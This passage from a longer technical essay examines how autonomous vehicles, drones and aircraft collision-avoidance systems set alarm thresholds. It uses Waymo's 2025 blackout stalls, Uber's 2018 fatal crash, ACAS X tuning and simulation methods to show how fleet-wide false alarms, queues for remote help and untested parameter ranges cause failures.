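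Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California regulator. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count includes stops caused by traffic as well as stops at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

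The remaining stops were a serious problem for the city. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The alarms also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders, which people needed to report the problems the stops caused. The emergency management department called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

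Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car did roughly what its designers intended. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. It has started sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections "more decisively". This partly raises the threshold for requesting confirmation and partly improves the information available to the car, since a known power cut explains a dark signal. Waymo's post doesn't give the number of confirmations that changed what a car did, so readers can't tell from it how many requests were false alarms.

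### Why a rate measured car by car misleads

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi works 16 hours a day and asks for help once every two hours, or about 2,900 times a year. If it asks six times an hour during one six-hour power cut, that adds 33 requests to the usual number. The car's yearly total rises by about 1%, too little to stand out in a test report. But every car in the area sends its extra requests in the same few hours, and the staff have to answer them all.

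The cars in a fleet run the same software, so a novel condition that triggers an alarm in one is likely to trigger alarms in the rest. This removes the staffing advantage that a large fleet would have over a small one if cars raised alarms independently, with some raising many alarms while others raised few.

The drone has the same problem with spare landing pads. Suppose 50 drones each land twice an hour and divert at the base-case threshold of 1.5. They make about 7 needless diversions an hour. If rain then darkens the ground everywhere and raises the score of every safe site by 1, needless diversions rise to 31 an hour. If the spare pads can take only 15 drones an hour, about half the diverted drones have nowhere to go, and they can't hover for long. The operator could limit the number of drones in the air to what the spare pads can take if every drone diverts.

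### A queue for remote help

The same kind of arithmetic shows how a help desk fails. In an invented example, a company has 800 cars in a city, and each asks for help once every two hours, making 400 requests an hour in total. The 12 people on duty take one minute to answer each request, so they can handle 720 an hour. If requests arrive at random, fewer than one in 20 has to wait for a free person, and the average wait across all requests is about half a second.

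Now a power cut makes each moving car send six requests an hour. Requests arrive at a rate of 4,800 an hour against the same capacity of 720, so the backlog starts to grow by 4,080 an hour. Growth then slows because waiting cars don't make new requests. About 430 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and about 650 after half an hour. The queue levels off when 680 cars are waiting and 120 are moving, because those 120 cars make the 720 requests an hour that the staff can answer. A typical car then drives for ten minutes and waits for 57.

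| Arrangement | Cars waiting at any moment | Time until the car can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 12 staff | 7 | 1 minute |
| Power cut, 12 staff | 680 | 57 minutes |
| Power cut, 24 staff | 560 | 23 minutes |
| Power cut, 48 staff | 320 | 7 minutes |
| Power cut, 12 staff, cars stop waiting after two minutes | about 130 | 2 minutes, mostly without an answer |

Doubling the staff helps little, because the cars they free soon need help again. Halving the time per answer would have the same effect. To keep the wait close to one minute, the company would need about 80 people, who would be busy 8% of the time on an ordinary day. Few companies will pay for that, although they could train other employees to step in. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.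 She and Koopman want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If we assume each answer took one minute, they could handle 1.4 requests per car per hour. Outsiders can't tell how close that is to the normal load, because Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

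Real queues can also be worse than this one. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed in pictures from the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order of the answers then matters, because telling a car to go is useless while the one in front of it is still waiting. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays grow beyond what the staff shortage would explain. He calls this speculation, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a triage system.

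### What a car should do when no answer comes

A time limit shortens the queue but leaves most decisions to a default. With a two-minute limit, the 12 people answer fewer than one request in five and the cars apply the default to the rest, so somebody has to choose that default as carefully as the threshold.

If the default is to cross, the cars make about 3,300 unconfirmed crossings an hour in the invented city, which is dangerous unless nearly all the requests were false alarms. If the default is to pull over and park, about 680 cars end up parked instead of waiting in the road. The company loses as much business as if they had waited, but the ambulance can get through. Parking requires a free kerb and a car that can reach it without help, so a car should ideally not enter a place where it can't stop safely until it has confirmed that it can leave.

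Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, if they can't contact their remote staff in time. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of this term needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't pause has arguably failed to provide its own fallback.

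The delay a request causes also depends on how many others are in the queue. A request that holds up traffic for one minute on a quiet afternoon may hold it up for an hour in a power cut. By the cost-ratio formula, the car should then need a much higher probability of harm before it sends a request. This supports Waymo's decision to make its cars more decisive, but only up to a point, because dark junctions are probably also more dangerous than lit ones, so more of the requests are justified.

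### A trigger for the whole fleet

The company can see within seconds that the help desk is about to fail by counting requests from the whole fleet, which no single car can do. In the invented city, the cars normally make about 7 requests a minute. Suppose a fleet-level trigger fires when there are 25 in one minute. If requests were independent and their rate never changed, chance alone would set it off about once in 44 years. In the power cut, the cars make 80 requests a minute, so they reach 25 in under 20 seconds. Actual request rates vary with rush hours and weather, so a real threshold would have to be higher, but the cars would reach even a threshold of 50 in less than 40 seconds.

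For this trigger, the company can use fallbacks that no car could carry out alone, such as refusing new rides, keeping cars out of the area, calling in more staff or switching every car to a different default. Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. On the day of the blackout, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service, while in the invented queue nearly all the damage is done within 30 minutes.

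An alert tied to dark traffic signals won't help when something else stops the cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks show, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An alert based on the number of stationary cars, whatever stopped them, would cover both events. Some of the cars in the Presidio ran out of power and needed a tow, so waiting is a fallback that works only for a limited time, even for a vehicle that can sit safely on the ground.

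### How people respond to frequent false alarms

People who receive many false alarms may stop acting on the real ones. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested this in the laboratory. Participants worked on a demanding task while hearing alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so those with 25% reliable alarms responded to roughly a quarter of them. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or to none.

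Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike and a missed hazard is much worse than a needless response. In the drone's base case, only 1.4% of diversions are warranted. An operator who approved that share at random would let the drone land on nearly 99% of unsafe sites, making the trigger almost useless. The volunteers in the experiment never faced alarms that were so rarely genuine, and an operator who knows what a damaged drone costs may behave differently.

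Evidence from experienced professionals is more encouraging. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored genuine ones or reacted more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and can check an alert against the radar.

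Waymo's remote assistants see a situation only when a car requests help, and they can make mistakes. According to Senator Markey's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. This single case doesn't show that overload makes such mistakes more common, but it does mean that a designer can't assume every answer is right, even if every answer comes on time.

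Before deployment, a team can test whether staff can handle the alarms by mixing staged hazards into ordinary requests, at the alarm rate staff will face in use, and recording how many they catch. Testing with equal numbers of real and false alarms would overestimate how many hazards they will catch.

### The delay in Uber's test car

Engineers who worry about false alarms can also go too far in suppressing them. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before.

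The software then held back its planned braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added this "action suppression" to stop the car making violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. During that second, the car alerted the human safety driver and handed over control, so the fallback was a person who had about a second to understand the situation and act.

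A rough calculation shows how much a second matters at that distance. It assumes a car travelling at 18 m/s (40 mph) that can brake at 7 m/s². If the car brakes fully 1.2 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, it hits her at about 5 m/s. If it waits one second before braking, it hits her at more than 16 m/s. If it brakes gently during that second, at 3 m/s², and fully afterwards, it hits her at about 12 m/s. Braking gently for a false alarm does little harm, so a designer can allow it at a much lower threshold than an emergency stop.

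The worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves since September 2016 and were the striking vehicle in only two, although those numbers don't show how many of the others followed needless braking. The mistake was to apply the same delay to every emergency. Spending a second on checking leaves nine seconds to respond when the obstacle is ten seconds away, but only 0.2 seconds when it is 1.2 seconds away.

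The car reacted so late mainly because its software kept changing how it classified Herzberg, and only partly because of the delay. With each change, the software treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement, and 4.4 seconds passed between detection and alarm. Software that kept this record would have had a better chance of predicting her path, and might have needed less protection against false alarms.

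### Cars that went on when they should have stopped

Waymo's recalls show that a fleet can stop too often in one situation and too rarely in another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator in July, covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

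The stated reason is that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. As the second possibility illustrates, a manoeuvre that avoids one hazard can take the car into another, so a team designing several triggers for one vehicle has to test them together. Part of the remedy was to make more remote assistance available to cars that enter a construction zone, which adds to the demand on the staff.

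Waymo finished installing the new software by 29 June. Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*), and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The resulting recall covers 4,488 cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these closed-lane events.

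The incidents came in clusters, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. Missed hazards can therefore cluster for the same reason false alarms do, because identical cars meet the same cones on the same night. A miss rate averaged over millions of miles doesn't show this clustering. The clustering gives the company a chance to limit the damage, because the first car to enter a closed lane could trigger a warning to all the others.

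A second recall in November concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The designer has to decide how long the car should keep obeying an instruction to stop after it loses sight of the person who gave it. Like the duration of Schiaparelli's warning flag, this is a safety setting and needs testing like any threshold.

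The recall documents don't support blaming these failures on the decision to make the cars more decisive after the power cut. The July report gives other reasons and doesn't mention dark signals. Cars were also moving off too early before the power cut. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed ten days before it, Waymo described cars that stopped for school buses and then set off while the buses' lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo's May 2026 recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. To find out whether a change made after too many false alarms has caused more missed hazards, a company has to count both kinds of error before and after the change, in the same kinds of situation.

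## Testing the decisions in simulation across a range of conditions

A threshold that works under the designer's best estimates can fail badly when those estimates are wrong, and simulation is the cheapest way to find out how badly. In a parameter sweep, the team keeps the decision rule fixed, varies the assumed conditions over stated ranges and simulates the same decisions under each combination. The example here is the drone's threshold of 0.43, which minimised the worst regret over a base case and a wet season.

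### Planning the sweep

The team first lists every uncertain quantity that affects the outcome. For the drone, the list includes the share of unsafe sites, the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe sites, the battery drain during a diversion and the number of free spare pads. Each quantity needs a range and a written reason for that range. A reviewer can check a range that comes from ten years of rainfall records. A range of 20% either side of the best estimate means little unless somebody can explain why the error couldn't be larger.

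The operator next sets the pass criteria, before anyone runs the simulation, because it is easy to find a criterion that a threshold meets once the results are in. For example, the operator might require a regret of at most 0.25 units per landing decision in every declared condition. Regret can be small where every threshold performs badly, so the operator also requires an average loss below 1 unit, about what the drone would lose by never landing at a new site.

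The US Food and Drug Administration asks for something similar in its 2019 guidance on adaptive clinical trials, whose designs can change as results arrive. If a sponsor can't calculate a trial's error rates by formula, the guidance recommends simulating the trial over a range of plausible scenarios. The main concern is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. That chance could be low on average across the scenarios but high in the one that turns out to be true.

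The simulation should cover the whole loop, from the sensor reading to the end of the fallback. At a threshold of 0.43, the drone diverts from a third of safe sites. The illustrative fleet of 50 drones, which makes 100 landings an hour, would then need about 33 spare landing slots an hour, but its pads can take only 15 drones. A simulation that stopped at the decision to divert would not reveal this shortage. Raising the threshold to about 1.04 would reduce diversions to what the pads can take, but it would also raise regret in the wet season to 1.1. The fleet's operator needs more pads or fewer drones, whatever the rest of the sweep shows. The results below assume enough pads.

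### Sweeping the drone's threshold

The table starts from the base case, where one site in 1,000 is unsafe and the gap between average scores is 3.

| Condition | Safe sites diverted from | Unsafe sites landed on | Average loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 33% | 0.5% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gap falls to 2 | 33% | 5.8% | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| One site in 100 unsafe | 33% | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.03 |
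| Gap of 2 and one site in 100 unsafe | 33% | 5.8% | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Gap of 1 and one site in 100 unsafe | 33% | 28% | 3.17 | 2.19 |

When only one quantity gets worse, the regret falls, because a threshold of 0.43 is too cautious for the base case and better suited to slightly worse conditions. A team that varied one quantity at a time could conclude that the threshold works well in all conditions. The threshold performs poorly only when both quantities get worse together, as they could in heavy rain.

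The next table gives the regret for 25 combinations, with values above the limit of 0.25 in bold.

| Gap between average scores | 1 in 1,000 unsafe | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | **0.69** |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | **0.87** | **2.24** |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | **0.80** | **2.19** | **5.04** |

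Suppose the declared conditions are a gap of 2 to 3 and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 unsafe sites. All twelve combinations in that range pass both criteria, but a gap of 2 with 1 in 100 sites unsafe passes only narrowly. At that rate of unsafe sites, the regret reaches the limit when the gap falls to 1.94, and rises to 0.29 at a gap of 1.9. If the true gap is 2, even a team with field scores from 750 unsafe sites would have only about a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the gap is at least 1.94.

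If the operator widens the declared range to include a gap of 1, the threshold of 0.43 has a worst regret of 2.19. The threshold of −0.16, which failed in the narrower range because its regret in the base case is 0.43, now does better, with a worst regret of 0.81. Neither passes, and no other single threshold would, because the lowest achievable worst regret is about 0.51. The operator can buy a better sensor, declare a narrower range or, if the drone can detect which weather it is in, use different thresholds in different weather.

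The bottom left cell has almost no regret, but its average loss is 0.62, nearly twice the base case's. No threshold could do noticeably better with such a weak sensor. The base case has a lower loss but a higher regret, so a different threshold would help there. Engineers need both figures to tell whether to change the threshold or improve the sensor.

### Why a single average hides failures

Suppose the drone makes 99% of its landing decisions in the base case and 1% in the worst condition of the first table, where the gap is 1 and one site in 100 is unsafe. The bad 1% raises the average loss over all decisions only from 0.34 to 0.37, but it produces about 85% of all landings on unsafe ground. The drone lands on 28% of unsafe sites in the worst condition, and the pooled miss rate of 3% doesn't accurately describe either condition.

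The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and both crews respond. An average of the two would depend mostly on how many pairs of each kind the simulation included.

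### Choosing which combinations to run

A grid works well for two quantities. With five quantities at ten levels each, 10,000 runs per combination would come to a billion.

A Latin hypercube spreads a small number of runs over many quantities. For 50 runs, the team divides each quantity's range into 50 equal slices and arranges the runs so that each slice is used exactly once. This covers each range evenly but may miss bad combinations. For any two quantities, there is about a 58% chance that none of the 50 runs has both in their worst tenth. The drone's failures are in a corner of this kind, where both quantities are near their worst values, so the team should add runs at the corners by hand.

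An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next run. Katz, Corso and colleagues used one in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) to find out how good an aircraft's camera system has to be. They described the camera by its field of view and by two numbers that set how its chance of detecting another aircraft falls with distance. They looked for all the combinations that kept the probability of a near mid-air collision in simulated encounters below 30%. For comparison, they first ran 10,000 encounters at every setting in a 21 × 21 × 8 grid, about 35 million in total.

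Their search simulates one encounter at a time. It favours settings that look likely to be safe or that have had few runs, and each result also counts partly towards neighbouring settings. A setting joins the safe set once the evidence gives at least 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the limit. On a simpler problem, balancing a simulated pendulum, testing the full grid took 4.41 million runs, and the search found most of the safe settings within 500 runs. After 2,000 runs, it had also wrongly accepted two unsafe settings.

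The saving depends on neighbouring settings having similar failure rates. These rates are least similar at the edge of the safe set, where the team most needs the answer. The method therefore uses the results to determine how far to share evidence around each setting. A cautious team would still rerun the settings near the edge without sharing evidence.

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, extend this kind of analysis to uncertainty scores. They argue that such a score has meaning only through how the rest of the system uses it, so requirements on the score must come from a limit on the whole system's performance. In a second analysis, they look for every size of input error at which a system's average cost stays below a limit, and treat a larger set as a sign of a more robust design. They apply both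 analyses to a self-driving system and a system that detects aircraft intruding on a runway. Because the second analysis uses average cost, it can accept a level of error that causes rare but severe failures. They note that other statistics could replace the average.

### How many runs are needed

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A team that sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

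The bound applies separately to each condition. If the team spreads 12,000 clean runs evenly over the drone's twelve declared combinations, each combination has 1,000 runs and a bound of 0.3%, although the pooled bound is 0.025%. To be 95% confident in all twelve bounds at once, the team should replace the 3 with about 5.5. The runs also have to be independent, so a thousand runs over the same simulated bog count as fewer than a thousand.

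Simulating ordinary flying wastes most runs, because only decisions at unsafe sites can produce a missed hazard. In the base case, a million ordinary landing decisions include only about 1,000 at unsafe sites, so simulating 1,000 unsafe sites directly measures the miss rate just as precisely. At a threshold of 0.43, the team would expect about five misses in those 1,000, which leaves a typical error of nearly half the estimate. Simulating 10,000 unsafe sites would reduce the error to about 14%. The team also needs the share of unsafe sites to calculate the accident rate, and this has to come from ground surveys because the simulation takes it as an input.

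Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common in simulation, then weights them to correct for it. Suppose the team lowers the average score of simulated unsafe sites from 3 to 0.43, so that half of them cause a miss. A score of 0.43 is then about 27 times as common as before, so a miss with that score counts as 1/27 of a miss. Misses with lower scores count for even less. With these weights, the estimated miss rate is still correct on average, and about 150 runs give the same precision as 10,000 unweighted runs at unsafe sites.

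It is hard to know which failures to make common. Lowering the scores makes obvious bogs, with scores of 3 or more, about a hundred times rarer. If the drone sometimes crashes while diverting from an obvious bog, a short run will probably contain no such crash, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. In their review of collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues say that a good sampling distribution can be hard to choose and describe a method that adjusts it over several rounds of simulation.

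### Searching for the most likely failures

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding failures, and it doesn't measure how often they occur. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulation, such as how the pilots turn and climb before the system gives an instruction. The algorithm earns a reward for causing a near mid-air collision. If there is no such collision, it loses more points the farther apart the aircraft pass. It also loses points for unlikely events, so it tends to find the most plausible route to a failure.

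Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched, and in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. These percentages are not failure rates, because the algorithm was designed to cause failures and started from positions likely to lead to them. The search is useful for the individual cases it found. In some two-aircraft encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so following the instruction brought them closer together. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

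They also searched for encounters that one system handled and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not, and 39 with the opposite result. A team planning to change a threshold could use the same method to find cases that the new value makes worse, which an improved average would hide.

A search that finds no failure proves little because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the failure may not exist or the algorithm may have missed it.

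### A proposal to certify one failure in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using statistical tests to certify AI systems such as automatic emergency brakes. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then test the system on random samples from that range, and the system would pass if an upper bound on its failure rate was below the acceptable probability. The paper's example uses aviation's limit of one in a billion, with 99% confidence.

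They say that the developer can calculate the number of samples beforehand from Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the number. The inequality limits how far an average of n independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. For a margin of t and a chance of error of α, it requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²).

If the margin is as small as the limit, one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10^18. At a million simulations a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The formula requires so many runs because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. For plain pass-or-fail runs, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule requires 4.6 billion runs without a failure, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is very conservative, but they discuss this as a risk of rejecting safe systems, not as a reason the test may be impossible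 to run.

Another problem with their method is that it estimates the probability of rare errors by extrapolating from a fitted curve. For each image, the software makes many small random changes and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A one-in-a-billion event is about six standard deviations from the average, far beyond anything in a sample of ordinary size. If the fitted standard deviation is 10% too small, the true probability is more than thirty times the calculated one. A statistical test can show that the curve fits the middle of the data, but not that it is accurate at the far end, which the certificate depends on.

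The example also mixes units. The limit is one failure in a billion hours, but the test measures failures per altered image. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one misread image were enough to cause a failure, a system that barely passed could fail about once in 9,000 hours.

Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept that would need testing on a real system. They say the certificate wouldn't cover conditions outside the chosen range. They are right to insist on publishing the limit before the test, and this would work just as well with a limit of one in 1,000, which a team can actually test.

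### How engineers tuned ACAS X

ACAS X applies the expected-loss rule on a large scale. Its designers assign a large loss to a near mid-air collision, which they define as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign smaller losses to alerting the pilot, strengthening an instruction and reversing it. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected loss in each situation, and stores the results in a table that the aircraft carries.

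*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team chose these costs. Over fifteen months, the team produced nine versions, simulated each one, and changed the costs where the results were poor. To measure safety, it generated millions of encounters from a statistical model of nine months of American radar data. To measure nuisance, it replayed more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters from 21 busy areas. To pass, a version had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

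The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but the separate measures showed that they gave more of the disruptive alerts that make a pilot climb or descend. The first version also reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and ruled out a second one.

By the ninth version, near-collisions had fallen to 1.48% of the number without any system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Near-collisions caused by the system itself fell from 1.62% to 0.81%. Holland and colleagues give two figures for the overall reduction in alerts, 59% in the summary and 50% in the detailed results. The reduction varied across the thirteen areas in their table, from 43% in Saint Louis and Seattle to 67% in Portland. One measure got slightly worse. Instructions that the system later had to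 strengthen rose by 6%, which they attribute to starting with the mildest instruction that might work.

The safety gain also depended on which encounters the engineers simulated. In Lee and colleagues' results, a later version's advantage over TCAS ranged from 17% to 54% across three sets of encounters. The advantage was 20% on the American radar model, down from the 59% that Holland and colleagues reported on that model in 2013. The drop must come from changes to the software or to how the engineers simulated it. ACAS X was safer than TCAS in every set, so the evidence that it is safer is much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of how much safer.

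Smith (2013) found that settings tuned for cruising flight weren't appropriate for landings on closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly near each other, and tuned a special mode for those landings. Drone operators could similarly tune separate modes for rooftops or riverbanks.

### Tuning to the simulator

A system that has been adjusted many times in a simulator may work better there than in the real world. Sybert Stroeve tested for this in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* by simulating the two collision avoidance systems differently. The usual method simulates each encounter once with perfect sensors, then adds a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance. Stroeve included the errors from the start, so they could change the systems' instructions as well as the distance.

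In one encounter, only one of the two pilots followed the system's instructions. Without sensor errors, the system reversed its first instruction and instructed that pilot to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. In one run with sensor errors, it instructed the pilot to descend faster, and the aircraft nearly collided. Correcting only the final distance could not reproduce this change in the system's instructions.

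Stroeve compared the two methods on sets of 50,000 encounters. For aircraft that turned but kept a steady climb, descent or level path, the fuller simulation raised the estimated probability of a near-collision by 63% for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, and by 5.6% for TCAS. For aircraft that changed their rate of climb without turning, it raised the estimate by 20% for ACAS Xa and 8% for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that engineers may have made ACAS Xa less robust by tuning it in simulations that used the shortcut. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. The sets don't reflect how often each kind of encounter occurs in real airspace, and ACAS Xa still handled most of the difficult encounters better than TCAS when the sensors were perfect.

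Pilot behaviour had the largest effect, far larger than the choice between the two systems. In one case, a pilot who responded slowly caused a near-collision that a pilot who ignored the instruction would have avoided. Standard simulations often assume that pilots respond correctly after five seconds, and TCAS assumes the same when it chooses an instruction. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the crew of one aircraft followed air traffic control instead of TCAS, and their aircraft collided with another. In their review, Katz and colleagues count TCAS's poor handling of behaviour outside its assumptions as a factor in the accident.

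A team can guard against tuning the threshold to one simulator by keeping a second, preferably built by other people, and using it only after the tuning is finished. If the team then adjusts the threshold to pass in the second simulator, it needs a third to test the new threshold.

### Missing factors and comparison with field data

More runs reduce random error but don't correct errors in the model. If the team simulates a million unsafe sites in the drone's base case, it will measure a miss rate of 0.51%, accurate to about 0.01 percentage points. But if one unsafe site in 50 is thin ice, which the camera can't distinguish from safe ground and which nobody put in the simulator, the true miss rate is 1.8%, more than three times the measured one. Hakuto-R Mission 1 had a gap of this kind, since its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on its approach path.

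Even the ranking of settings may not carry over from simulation to the real world. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how many planned movements a robot arm should make before it takes a new camera image and plans again. With five movements at a time, the arm succeeded in 87% of simulated attempts but only 17% of real ones. With fifty, it succeeded in 57% of simulated attempts and 37% of real ones, so the ranking reversed. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, and the robot's software was trained separately for them, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the simulator. The reversal is still a good reason to try more than one setting on real hardware.

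Field tests are too few to measure rare failures, but they can test the simulator. During the development of ACAS Xa, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters. By the 3/n rule, even 279 encounters without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate in such encounters was below about 1%. According to Katz and colleagues' review, the engineers used the flights to correct the simulation and found several performance problems. A nine-month trial in ordinary service then showed that the system's early warnings and its tracking of other aircraft also needed changes.

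The drone's team can make the same comparison without risking a drone, because the drone only has to fly over a site to score it. Suppose the team surveys 300 sites that ground staff know to be unsafe. If the simulated miss rate of 0.51% is right, there is a 2% chance that five or more will score below 0.43. If the true rate is 1.8% because the simulator leaves out ice, the chance is 64%. The survey has to include icy sites, so someone should choose the sites by asking local people what is dangerous, not from the simulator's list of hazards.

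False alarms are easier to check because there are many of them. The simulation predicts that the drone will divert from 33% of safe sites. If the drone diverts from 45% of the sites a ground team has confirmed as safe, then safe ground in the new region scores about 0.3 higher than the simulator assumed. In that case, the team should correct the simulator and repeat the sweep.

Comparison has to continue after deployment. Every time TCAS or ACAS X tells a pilot to climb or descend, it broadcasts a record of the instruction, which regulators and researchers collect. In an earlier version of TCAS, the rules for reversing an instruction relied on assumptions and engineering judgement. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports that engineers had to re-evaluate them because of experience in service.

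## Locking the threshold and deciding what may reopen it

The sweep shows where a threshold of 0.43 works, but that is of little use if someone can change the threshold afterwards. Locking means fixing a threshold, or the rule that computes it, before anyone sees the results or events it will be applied to. This keeps a team from picking the threshold that makes its own test look best, and an operator from relaxing the threshold because a flight is late.

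### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Suppose the drone's operator accepts a trigger only if it misses at most 5 of 100 unsafe test sites. A trigger that misses 8% of unsafe sites overall has an 18% chance of passing by luck. If the team keeps adjusting it without improving it, and retests it on 100 fresh unsafe sites each time, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 86%. Someone who read only about the last attempt couldn't tell this trigger from one that meets the limit.

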